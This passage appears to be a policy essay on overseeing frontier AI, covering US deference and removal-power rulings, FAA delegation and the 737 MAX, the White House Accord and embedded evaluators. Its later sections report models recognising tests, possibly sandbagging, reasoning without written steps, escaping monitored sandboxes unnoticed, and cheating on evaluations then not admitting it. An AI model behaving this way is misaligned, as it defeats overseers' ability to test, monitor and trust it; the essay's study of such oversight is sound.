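For forty years, American courts also deferred to agencies on questions of law. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still consider the agency's view. They continue to defer to agencies on facts and policy. Congress can still give an agency discretion by using a word such as "appropriate"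 or by telling the agency to define a term.

It therefore matters greatly whether a judge sees a dispute as about law or about facts. In May 2025 the Court ruled on an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. A federal agency had to prepare a "detailed" statement of the project's environmental effects. Its statement was more than 3,600 pages long but did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Court held that judges decide what "detailed" means, but that they should give the agency substantial deference on whether a particular statement is detailed enough, because that is mainly a factual question.

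A Harvard Law Review comment on the case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), objects that the Court gave no principle for dividing the question this way, and that the judges could just as easily have decided for themselves how much detail the law required. The choice mattered less before 2024. A study it cites of two agencies found that courts upheld about 64% of decisions, whether the dispute was about law or policy.

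Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) reads the ruling more narrowly. Agencies must still stay within a "zone of reasonableness". Three of the eight justices reached the same result without deferring, so the case is a poor test of how much deference the Court will give when the outcome depends on it.

The line between law and fact resembles Simon's line between values and facts only when Congress has supplied the values. A judge who interprets a clear statute finds out what elected representatives chose, and the agency applies that choice to the evidence. If Congress left the choice open, someone else has to make it, and a judge has no better claim to make it than a scientist does.

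### What is a "catastrophic risk"?

In Tern's case, the answers would probably look like this:

| Question about Tern | If the law says only "catastrophic risk" | If the law tells the agency to define the term |
|---|---|---|
| Does a purely financial disaster count? | A court decides | The agency decides, within reason |
| How likely is Tern to cause a catastrophe? | The agency decides, and courts defer | The agency decides, and courts defer |
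| How likely is too likely? | A court may set a minimum, and the agency has discretion above it | The agency decides in a published rule |
| Did the agency explain its decision properly? | A court checks | A court checks |

The hardest question is how likely a harm must be to count as a "risk" under the law. If scientists put the chance of a catastrophic epidemic at 2% and the agency blocks the release, the company could argue that 2% is too low, while the agency could say that any chance is enough.

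The Supreme Court faced a similar dispute in 1980 over benzene, which causes cancer. Its leading opinion allowed the workplace safety regulator to act only against a "significant" risk. A one in a billion chance of death from a drink of water would clearly not be significant, while a one in a thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol fumes might be. The regulator needed evidence for its estimate of the risk, but the opinion accepted that calling a given level "significant" would be largely a policy choice. This is close to the separation between *p* and the ratio in the Tern example, except that an agency makes both judgements.

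It would be better for Congress to make the agency define unacceptable AI risk by regulation, as it did with nuclear plants. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court mentions a law on plant defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term Congress told the NRC to define by regulation. A similar clause for AI would require the agency to say in advance whether it would tolerate a 1% chance of catastrophe. The public could comment on the threshold, Congress could change it, and nobody could choose it to suit Tern's results.

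### Who can dismiss the experts?

Officials with legal discretion may not feel free to use it if a politician can dismiss them at any time. For ninety years, the heads of many American regulators had some protection against dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that President Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy differences. Congress had allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and it later used similar wording for other expert commissions.

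In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the grounds for removal listed in the FTC Act. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

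Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them. In Roberts's view, voters then know whom to blame when officials use power badly, "and whom to fire". Roberts also doubted that independence takes politics out of regulation. He argued that it doesn't lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance", because officials free of the president often become more dependent on Congress.

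Three justices dissented, arguing that the majority had unsettled more than a century of law and left the position of civil servants unclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The research service thinks the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court upheld its governors' protection from removal, citing the central bank's distinct history, though Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow.

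The president could therefore dismiss the leaders of any agency with the power to block Tern. But the Court left some room for independent bodies that only investigate and report. It said that an office with powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may hold no executive power, and that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. Congress could probably create an AI testing body that reported to it, like the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The president could not dismiss the body's director for publishing an unwelcome finding about Tern, but the body could not stop the release.

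The administration has also weakened protection for some career staff. Managers normally have to give reasons and notice before dismissing a career civil servant, and the employee can appeal. Caputo (2026) notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that a rule of February 2026 removed these procedures for a new category of jobs called Schedule Policy/Career, and that an executive order in June put the rule into effect. When the government proposed the change, it expected to move about 50,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce, into the category. Unions have challenged the policy in court.

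A reasonable argument for Schedule Policy/Career is that easier dismissals might have helped the appointee manage staff who called a change "not possible" when they merely disliked it. The government also says managers may not use the category to demand political loyalty.

However, the category covers jobs that influence policy, and Appleby argued that people call whatever they decide at their own level "policy". A scientist who judges whether nine successes out of 20 is significant influences policy without holding political office. If the government moved such scientists into the new category, the people who estimate *p* would lose protection along with the people who advise on what to do about it.

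### A nuclear regulator under closer control

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a useful case for seeing what happens when a president takes closer control of an expert regulator. Congress created it in 1974 because the previous agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Its five commissioners serve fixed terms, and the law allowed the president to dismiss them only for cause.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their important rules to the White House for review. In May he told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its regulations and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, without giving a cause.

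The May order mixes two kinds of instruction. According to the order, the NRC tried to protect people from the most remote risks without enough regard for the downsides. This is a view about how bad a delay is compared with an accident, and an elected president is entitled to hold it. Congress had moved in the same direction in 2024, when members of both parties voted to add efficiency to the NRC's mission.

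But the order also calls the linear no-threshold model flawed. Under this model, regulators assume that even tiny doses of radiation carry a proportionate risk of cancer. Scientists disagree about the model, and Weinberg used the effects of very low doses as an example of a question that science may be unable to answer. Being elected doesn't make a president better able to answer it, but a president could still say how cautious the NRC should be while scientists disagree, without declaring one side wrong.

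In July 2025 E&E News reported that a member of the administration's cost-cutting team had told leaders of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense departments had already tested. The remark may have meant only that the NRC should not repeat good work, but a commissioner who had just watched a colleague lose his job might take it as a warning. In September Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the administration could dismiss him on any day.

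There is still little evidence of an effect on safety decisions. NRC staff finished their safety review of a new reactor in Wyoming, designed by the company TerraPower, in 18 months instead of the originally planned 27. The commission approved construction in March 2026. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the staff had postponed a final judgement on whether the design could do without a conventional containment building. The postponement does not prove carelessness, because the NRC often leaves such questions until a company applies to operate a reactor.

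A faster review could mean less duplication or less care, and it is impossible to tell which from the schedule alone. The reactor will not run for years, and a mistake in the review might not show up until long after that. If the threat of dismissal influenced anyone's judgement, it probably left no written record.

### Should presidents control expert regulators?

The democratic case for political control is strong where officials set priorities. Nobody elects a nuclear commissioner or an AI scientist, and a regulator that blocks a useful reactor or model deprives the public of its benefits. A president who can dismiss overcautious regulators can correct this, and voters can remove the president.

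That last check is weak because voters choose a president once every four years for many reasons, and few will be thinking about the approval of one reactor. A president may also gain from a release in June and leave office before an epidemic begins. This is the usual argument for independent central banks, since politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave others to deal with the inflation.

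Caputo agrees with the Supreme Court that government has become too complicated for courts, Congress and the public to oversee. In one case, regulators took three years and dealt with 700,000 comments to change a single air pollution limit. But he thinks the Court and the president are making government easier to understand in ways that make it less able to do difficult work.

A president has a good claim to set the ratio but not the estimate, and the threat of dismissal can influence either.

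Congress may still be able to protect the scientists' estimate through procedural rules. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about the procedures agencies must follow. Congress could require an agency to publish its scientists' estimate before its leaders decide, and to publish the leaders' reasons if they depart from it. The president could still dismiss anyone he chose, but he would find it harder to overrule the scientists unnoticed.

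### Officials who only advise

Most government AI testers cannot block a model, so many of these limits do not apply to them directly. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2016) explains that American courts generally review only "final agency action". If CAISSI told the Commerce Secretary that Tern was dangerous, the company usually could not sue until he acted on the advice. If CAISSI wrongly called Tern safe and nobody acted, there might be no final action to challenge.

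A court can examine advice indirectly when it reviews a decision that relied on it. A Secretary who banned Tern because of a badly designed test would have trouble giving reasons that fit the evidence. This check is weak for export controls, where CAISSI's advice has mattered most, because Congress has exempted those controls from the statute that requires such reasons.

Advice can also become so influential that judges treat it as a decision. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed ranchers to challenge a wildlife agency's opinion about a water project. The agency running the project was formally free to ignore the opinion, but risked penalties if it did. If Congress made a good report from CAISI a condition of selling models to the government, a company with a bad report could similarly argue that it should be able to challenge the report in court.

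EU courts review acts that have legal effects, so a company could not normally challenge a warning from the scientific panel until the Commission acted on it.

The lack of legal limits on advisers is reasonable as long as they really only advise. If companies could sue over every unfavourable test, testers might stop publishing results. But without legal limits, the main limits on advisers come from their superiors, who can decline to publish a finding or move its author to another job.

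### Why these limits stop at the company door

None of these rules would require Tern's chief executive to explain why two weeks of testing was enough. Nondelegation, Meroni and Carltona apply to power that belongs to a legislature or a minister, and a company does not get its power to build a model from either. Courts review whether agency officials used public authority properly, but they will usually consider a company's decision only if somebody claims that it caused harm, broke a contract or violated a law.

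American law stops private companies from governing one another. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. Congress likewise could not let OpenAI write binding safety rules for its competitors. But when OpenAI decides how much risk to accept from its own model, the law treats this as a business decision, even though strangers bear part of the risk.

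Private bodies can also shape an official decision without making it. A private company calculates the figures that the FCC uses to set telecommunications charges, and Consumers' Research complained that the FCC rubber-stamped them. The Supreme Court said it did not matter how often the FCC changed the figures, because they could not take effect without its approval. By that reasoning, an agency could accept a developer's own test results every time and still legally be the decision-maker.

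## Can regulators leave the checking to developers and auditors?

An agency that accepts a developer's own test results usually has practical reasons. The developer's engineers outnumber the agency's officials, know the product better, and can start testing much earlier. In 2019 the acting head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and an extra $1.8 billion to do all the checks it left to manufacturers. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is also too small to do all its checks itself.

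But an official who relies on Tern's own testers is judging whether they are competent and honest, rather than whether Tern is safe. Most of the evidence for that judgment comes from documents their employer provides. If Tern later helps someone shut down a hospital, the company can say the government accepted its results, and the government can say it trusted the company.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that he based the proposal on the FAA. The FAA could have blocked the Boeing 737 MAX, but it approved the aircraft without fully understanding its flight-control software.

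### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

Employees of aircraft manufacturers have carried out checks for the FAA for decades. The agency used to appoint these engineers, and they reported directly to it. Under a later system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in its ODA unit, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

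The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The version Boeing first described to the FAA worked only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A false reading from a single sensor could now trigger it repeatedly.

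Some of the FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but the engineers who assessed the system and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots did not know the software existed.

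The Boeing employees who worked for the FAA could have corrected this. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them to the agency. Boeing had learned in 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS switched on by mistake in a simulator, a result he considered catastrophic. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents in the ODA unit said they had noticed possible undue pressure.

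The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The crew on the previous day's flight had faced the same fault and survived because an off-duty pilot told them which switches to use. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) notes that the captain did not mention those switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn about them.

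In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

### Was delegation to blame?

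The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the House report, blamed both Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." They said in the committee's preliminary findings that Boeing employees who worked for the FAA had an inherent conflict of interest, and that FAA managers, under Boeing's influence, had rejected their own experts' concerns.

The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, denied that the system was broken. The agency argued that its procedures had consistently produced safe designs, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The inspector general agreed that the FAA's safety record had historically been excellent. On this view, delegation had worked for decades and the FAA had supervised it badly in one case.

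This defence is partly right. Even an FAA engineer who had personally checked the first version of MCAS would have missed the danger unless Boeing had mentioned the later change. The FAA itself decided to keep the MAX flying after the first crash. But the agency, which kept the riskiest questions for itself, relied heavily on Boeing to identify them. Good Morning America reports that, according to the House investigation, Boeing avoided presenting MCAS as a new system partly to escape closer scrutiny. A regulator can safely delegate routine checks only if it can tell for itself which checks are routine.

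An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by letting developers approve minor updates themselves. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have classed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o as minor.

The FAA and the inspector general agreed that Boeing had largely followed the established certification process. The House committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, complained that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". An audit that checks a company's work against inadequate rules can likewise find an unsafe product compliant.

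### What the FAA took back

Congress tightened the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve new members of an ODA unit. It must also examine a company's assumptions about pilots before it delegates checks on critical features. Managers who interfere with the unit's work can face fines.

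Two months later the inspector general still doubted that the FAA could spot the next serious problem at Boeing. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. Nobody died, but the FAA responded by limiting how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build.

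The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to fly. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months of similar findings from both, the FAA fully restored Boeing's authority on 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

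That was a sensible way to test a delegate, and an AI regulator could copy it by repeating a sample of a developer's tests. But it compared only checks on finished aircraft, so it would not have found the fault in MCAS. That fault was in the design, and every MAX built exactly to plan had it.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has left more to AI developers than the FAA left to Boeing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

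1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the other three layers.

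The accord resembles the "three lines" model that many banks use to manage risk. In that model, the managers who run a business are responsible for its risks, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

| Role | Three lines model | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the work and its controls | First line: managers | Internal controls |
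| Monitors and challenges | Second line: risk and compliance staff | Internal team |
| Checks the first two, independently of management | Third line: internal auditors | No separate layer |
| Gives an outside view | External auditors and regulators | External auditor or evaluator |
| Oversees everything | The board | Independent board committee |

The accord mentions "internal" auditors once, in its description of the board committee, so the internal team may be meant as the third line. But that team is also supposed to make sure problems get fixed, and people who have overseen a fix are poorly placed to judge it. The accord does not require the team to be independent of the managers it checks. That may matter, since most of the companies in SaferAI's comparison scored zero on internal audit.

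No government body enforces the accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Amodei called it only a start. Business Standard points out that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, so each company can choose its own. The signatories did agree that turning the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

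Other laws could still give the accord some force. California's SB 53 would require a company to follow these controls if it wrote them into its published safety framework. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit could face a claim for deceiving them.

### What have the companies done since?

The companies agreed on their first deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. By the end of the month, each is to set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The promise about the fourth layer is looser. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

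An auditor hired in December may therefore start work before the company has settled the standards to audit against. Stan (2026) also points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. The two companies' agreements differ a good deal.

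On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and safety practices. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but that METR can object to the removals in public. Other evaluators have less independence. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

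METR normally cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of Anthropic's models. Not seeing the design could be a serious gap, because the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed were worried about designs that hide a model's reasoning. Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company says it tries to share design details when there is a strong enough reason.

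OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models might secretly work against their developer. It can study training data, code and intermediate model versions, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview.

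OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a monitor, and no log showed it, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

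The newsletter welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, and discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. OpenAI seems to have given its evaluators less freedom than Anthropic gave METR, but OpenAI's evaluators can look at models during training, when nobody else outside the company could see a problem.

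### Can evaluators inside a company hold it to account?

Six people cannot read everything a frontier developer produces. Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, as security specialist Jacob Krell points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. METR's investigators at OpenAI had so much material to review after the Hugging Face attack that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

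A small team can still find a bad argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that a staff survey in the report had too few participants and overly broad questions. A reviewer like METR might have asked the company behind Tern why its biology trial had only 20 people per group.

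METR can disagree publicly with Anthropic, but Anthropic can proceed anyway. This arrangement provides only answerability unless the board, a regulator or a large customer regularly acts on METR's findings.

Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate, even when they take no money from them. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. But Anthropic chose METR and can decline to renew the arrangement, and METR could evaluate little without access. METR has acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other developers affected how it worded its report on OpenAI.

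### Licensed verifiers and the Enron problem

A draft US bill, the Great American AI Act, would rely on licensed private verifiers. The UN's scientific panel lists a similar idea, called regulatory markets, among its options for governments. As Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it, companies buy oversight from private supervisors, which a government licenses and supervises.

Private verifiers could hire specialists faster and pay them more than a government can. One proposal would require CAISI to test models before release, but would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that this requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to test on time. A licensing system could also let a verifier withhold approval, which METR cannot do at Anthropic.

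However, Arthur Andersen was also a licensed auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the work. Enron collapsed in 2001, and the next year Andersen was convicted of obstructing the investigation and went out of business. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction.

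Congress responded by stopping auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also had independent directors choose the auditor, and created a board, funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers, to inspect audit firms. Similar rules would suit AI verifiers. A verifier that also sold safety tools to Tern's company would have a reason to overlook the tools' faults, and a company that could replace a strict verifier would eventually find a lenient one. A government could prevent this by assigning verifiers itself, or by requiring a developer to disclose every verifier that had refused to approve a model.

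The government would still need enough experts to supervise the verifiers. With only a few dozen, it could end up in the FAA's position, approving the work of people who knew far more than its own staff did.

### A supervisor who can stop the work

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a resident supervisor for each frontier developer, modelled on banking. Its staff would have the same access as employees. All participating developers would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would run the fund and appoint the staff, so no company could dismiss its own supervisor. (Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may have an interest in the idea.)

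The supervisor would first take a concern to a named senior person at the company, then to the board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. If that failed, the supervisor could stop actions on a short published list. The suggested actions are starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, and letting agents work outside a closed test environment. The company could appeal quickly, and only the independent body could extend an emergency stop.

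| | Accord auditor | Embedded evaluator | Licensed verifier | Resident supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer | Anthropic rules out financial dependence on it | Usually the developer | A common fund |
| Who appoints? | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed firms | An independent body |
| What do they see? | Whatever the contract allows | Nearly what staff see at Anthropic, and agreed topics at OpenAI | Whatever the licence rules require | What staff see |
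| What may they publish? | Whatever the contract allows | Findings, with some removals | Whatever the licence rules allow | A summary, with reasons for anything withheld |
| What if they disagree? | They report to the board committee | They can say so publicly | They could refuse approval | They can escalate, then stop listed actions |

A supervisor may have strong powers and still not use them well. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and listed 382 points that needed action. The bank still lost its customers' confidence, and in March 2023 the government arranged a takeover by rival bank UBS in a single weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that supervisors need to use the powers they have.

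FINMA had a reason to hesitate, though. It could not fine banks, and withdrawing the licence of such a large one might have caused the panic it wanted to prevent. A regulator that can only write letters or do something drastic is more likely to write letters, and the bank knows this. The proposed AI supervisor could avoid this problem if it had smaller powers, such as pausing one training run for two days. It should also have to record its decisions not to act, as the authors suggest, so that someone could later ask why a regulator that saw 382 problems never used its strongest power.

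A supervisor chosen for technical skill has no better claim than Tern's testers to weigh a delay against the harm it might prevent. Legislators, or a body they appoint, should therefore write the list of stops and the conditions for using them, and let the supervisor judge whether a company has met those conditions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would begin with a contract between the developers and the independent body, and turn it into law later. Bank supervision in New York began in a similar way in the nineteenth century, when the city's banks let their clearing house inspect them and expel any that did not pass. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments with one another. An AI developer that left a supervision contract to finish a training run would lose little more than good publicity, unless its customers, insurers or suppliers of computing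 power refused to deal with it. Until they do, a supervisor would need a statute to stop a developer determined to continue.

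## Does complexity excuse decision makers?

Supervisors, directors and judges can question a safety decision only if somebody can explain it. When a decision about an AI model turns out badly, the person who made it may answer that the system was too complex. If true, that answer would excuse different things depending on whether it means that outsiders cannot understand the system, that no single insider understands all of it, or that nobody understands it at all.

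| Claim | What it would excuse | What it would not excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot understand the system | A legislator who cannot check the statistics | A developer that gives no reasons |
| No single insider understands all of it | An engineer who missed a fault in a colleague's part | Managers who gave nobody the job of checking how the parts fit together |
| Nobody understands it | A tester who failed to foresee a new kind of failure | An executive who approved the model as if somebody understood it |

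A member of parliament probably can't check the confidence interval in Tern's biology trial, but they can ask why testing stopped after two weeks and notice if the answer is evasive. Judges do something similar when they defer to an agency's technical predictions but still insist on reasons.

Some outsiders could also follow the details if the details could be discussed openly. Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but it disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to keep other developers from getting information that could speed up their work. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it has nothing to do with complexity. A regulator could still examine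 the evidence if it kept it confidential.

No single person understands all of an airliner either. The FAA engineers who assessed MCAS without knowing about Boeing's later change to it had a fair excuse for missing the danger. The people who divided up the work had no such excuse, because it was their job to make sure that news of changes reached the engineers who needed to know.

The claim that nobody understands the system is partly true of every frontier model, because developers train these models rather than write them line by line, and nobody can fully explain why one gives a particular answer. Nissenbaum warned that people treat software bugs as nobody's fault, and this is even more tempting when nobody understands the model. But an executive who knows that nobody understands Tern has important information, which may be a reason to refuse approval.

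Not understanding how a system works is not always a decisive reason against approving it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They could see its effects on patients. An executive could likewise approve Tern without knowing how it produces code, provided that tests reliably show how it will behave in use. The comparison fails if a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

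### Tests that need more interpretation

Much of the evidence about an AI agent comes from monitoring. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers typically use one frontier model to monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor reviews the agent's actions and the written reasoning in which it plans them.

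In May 2026 UK AISI published a report on how this kind of oversight might erode, based on 25 expert interviews and introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* AISI researchers then tracked the problem in tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

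The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals little if the model can do this much reasoning without writing it down.

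UK AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The researchers had switched off its safeguards. The monitor still caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes.

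Suppose Tern leaves a stray password alone in 98 of 100 test runs, but in 90 of the 100 its reasoning mentions that this may be a test. If both failures came from the other ten runs, the failure rate in real use might be closer to 20% than to 2%. Ten runs are too few to tell, and Tern might have suspected a test in those runs too without writing it down, so somebody has to judge which figure to give the executives.

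Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its 2026 risk report. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic is making its tests more realistic but admits that its measures of whether a model has recognised a test are imperfect.

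Good results have also become ambiguous. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitoring raised about half as many serious flags for Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When researchers in another test told the models to alter their written reasoning in particular ways, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. Fewer flags could mean that Astra behaves better, that it is harder to catch, or both.

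Even a simple count depends on judgement. In July UK AISI found that all five leading models it examined had cheated in its cybersecurity tests, for instance by looking up answers online. When testers asked, the models admitted the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The institute used an AI monitor to find the cheating. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and each time someone had to decide what counted as a false alarm. AISI therefore treats its totals as lower bounds.

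### When is it reasonable to rely on experts?

An executive who cannot interpret such results has to rely on people who can. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree with them, their qualifications and standing, their interests and biases, and their track records.

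Goldman thought a novice could use this evidence without mastering the subject. Someone who cannot check a technical premise can still notice that one expert answers objections while the other ignores them. A novice can also check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse by looking up on the day, without knowing how to calculate the date. Goldman also warned against simply counting the experts on each side, because a guru with a thousand obedient followers is no more likely to be right than one with ten.

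Much of this evidence is missing or weak for frontier AI:

- **Interests.** Most of the people who know a frontier model well work for its developer. Outside evaluators such as METR need the developer's permission to study it.
- **Agreement.** Engineers at one company share tools, test results and a launch date, so ten of them who agree may amount to little more than one opinion.
- **Qualifications.** Evaluators have no licence or generally accepted examination.
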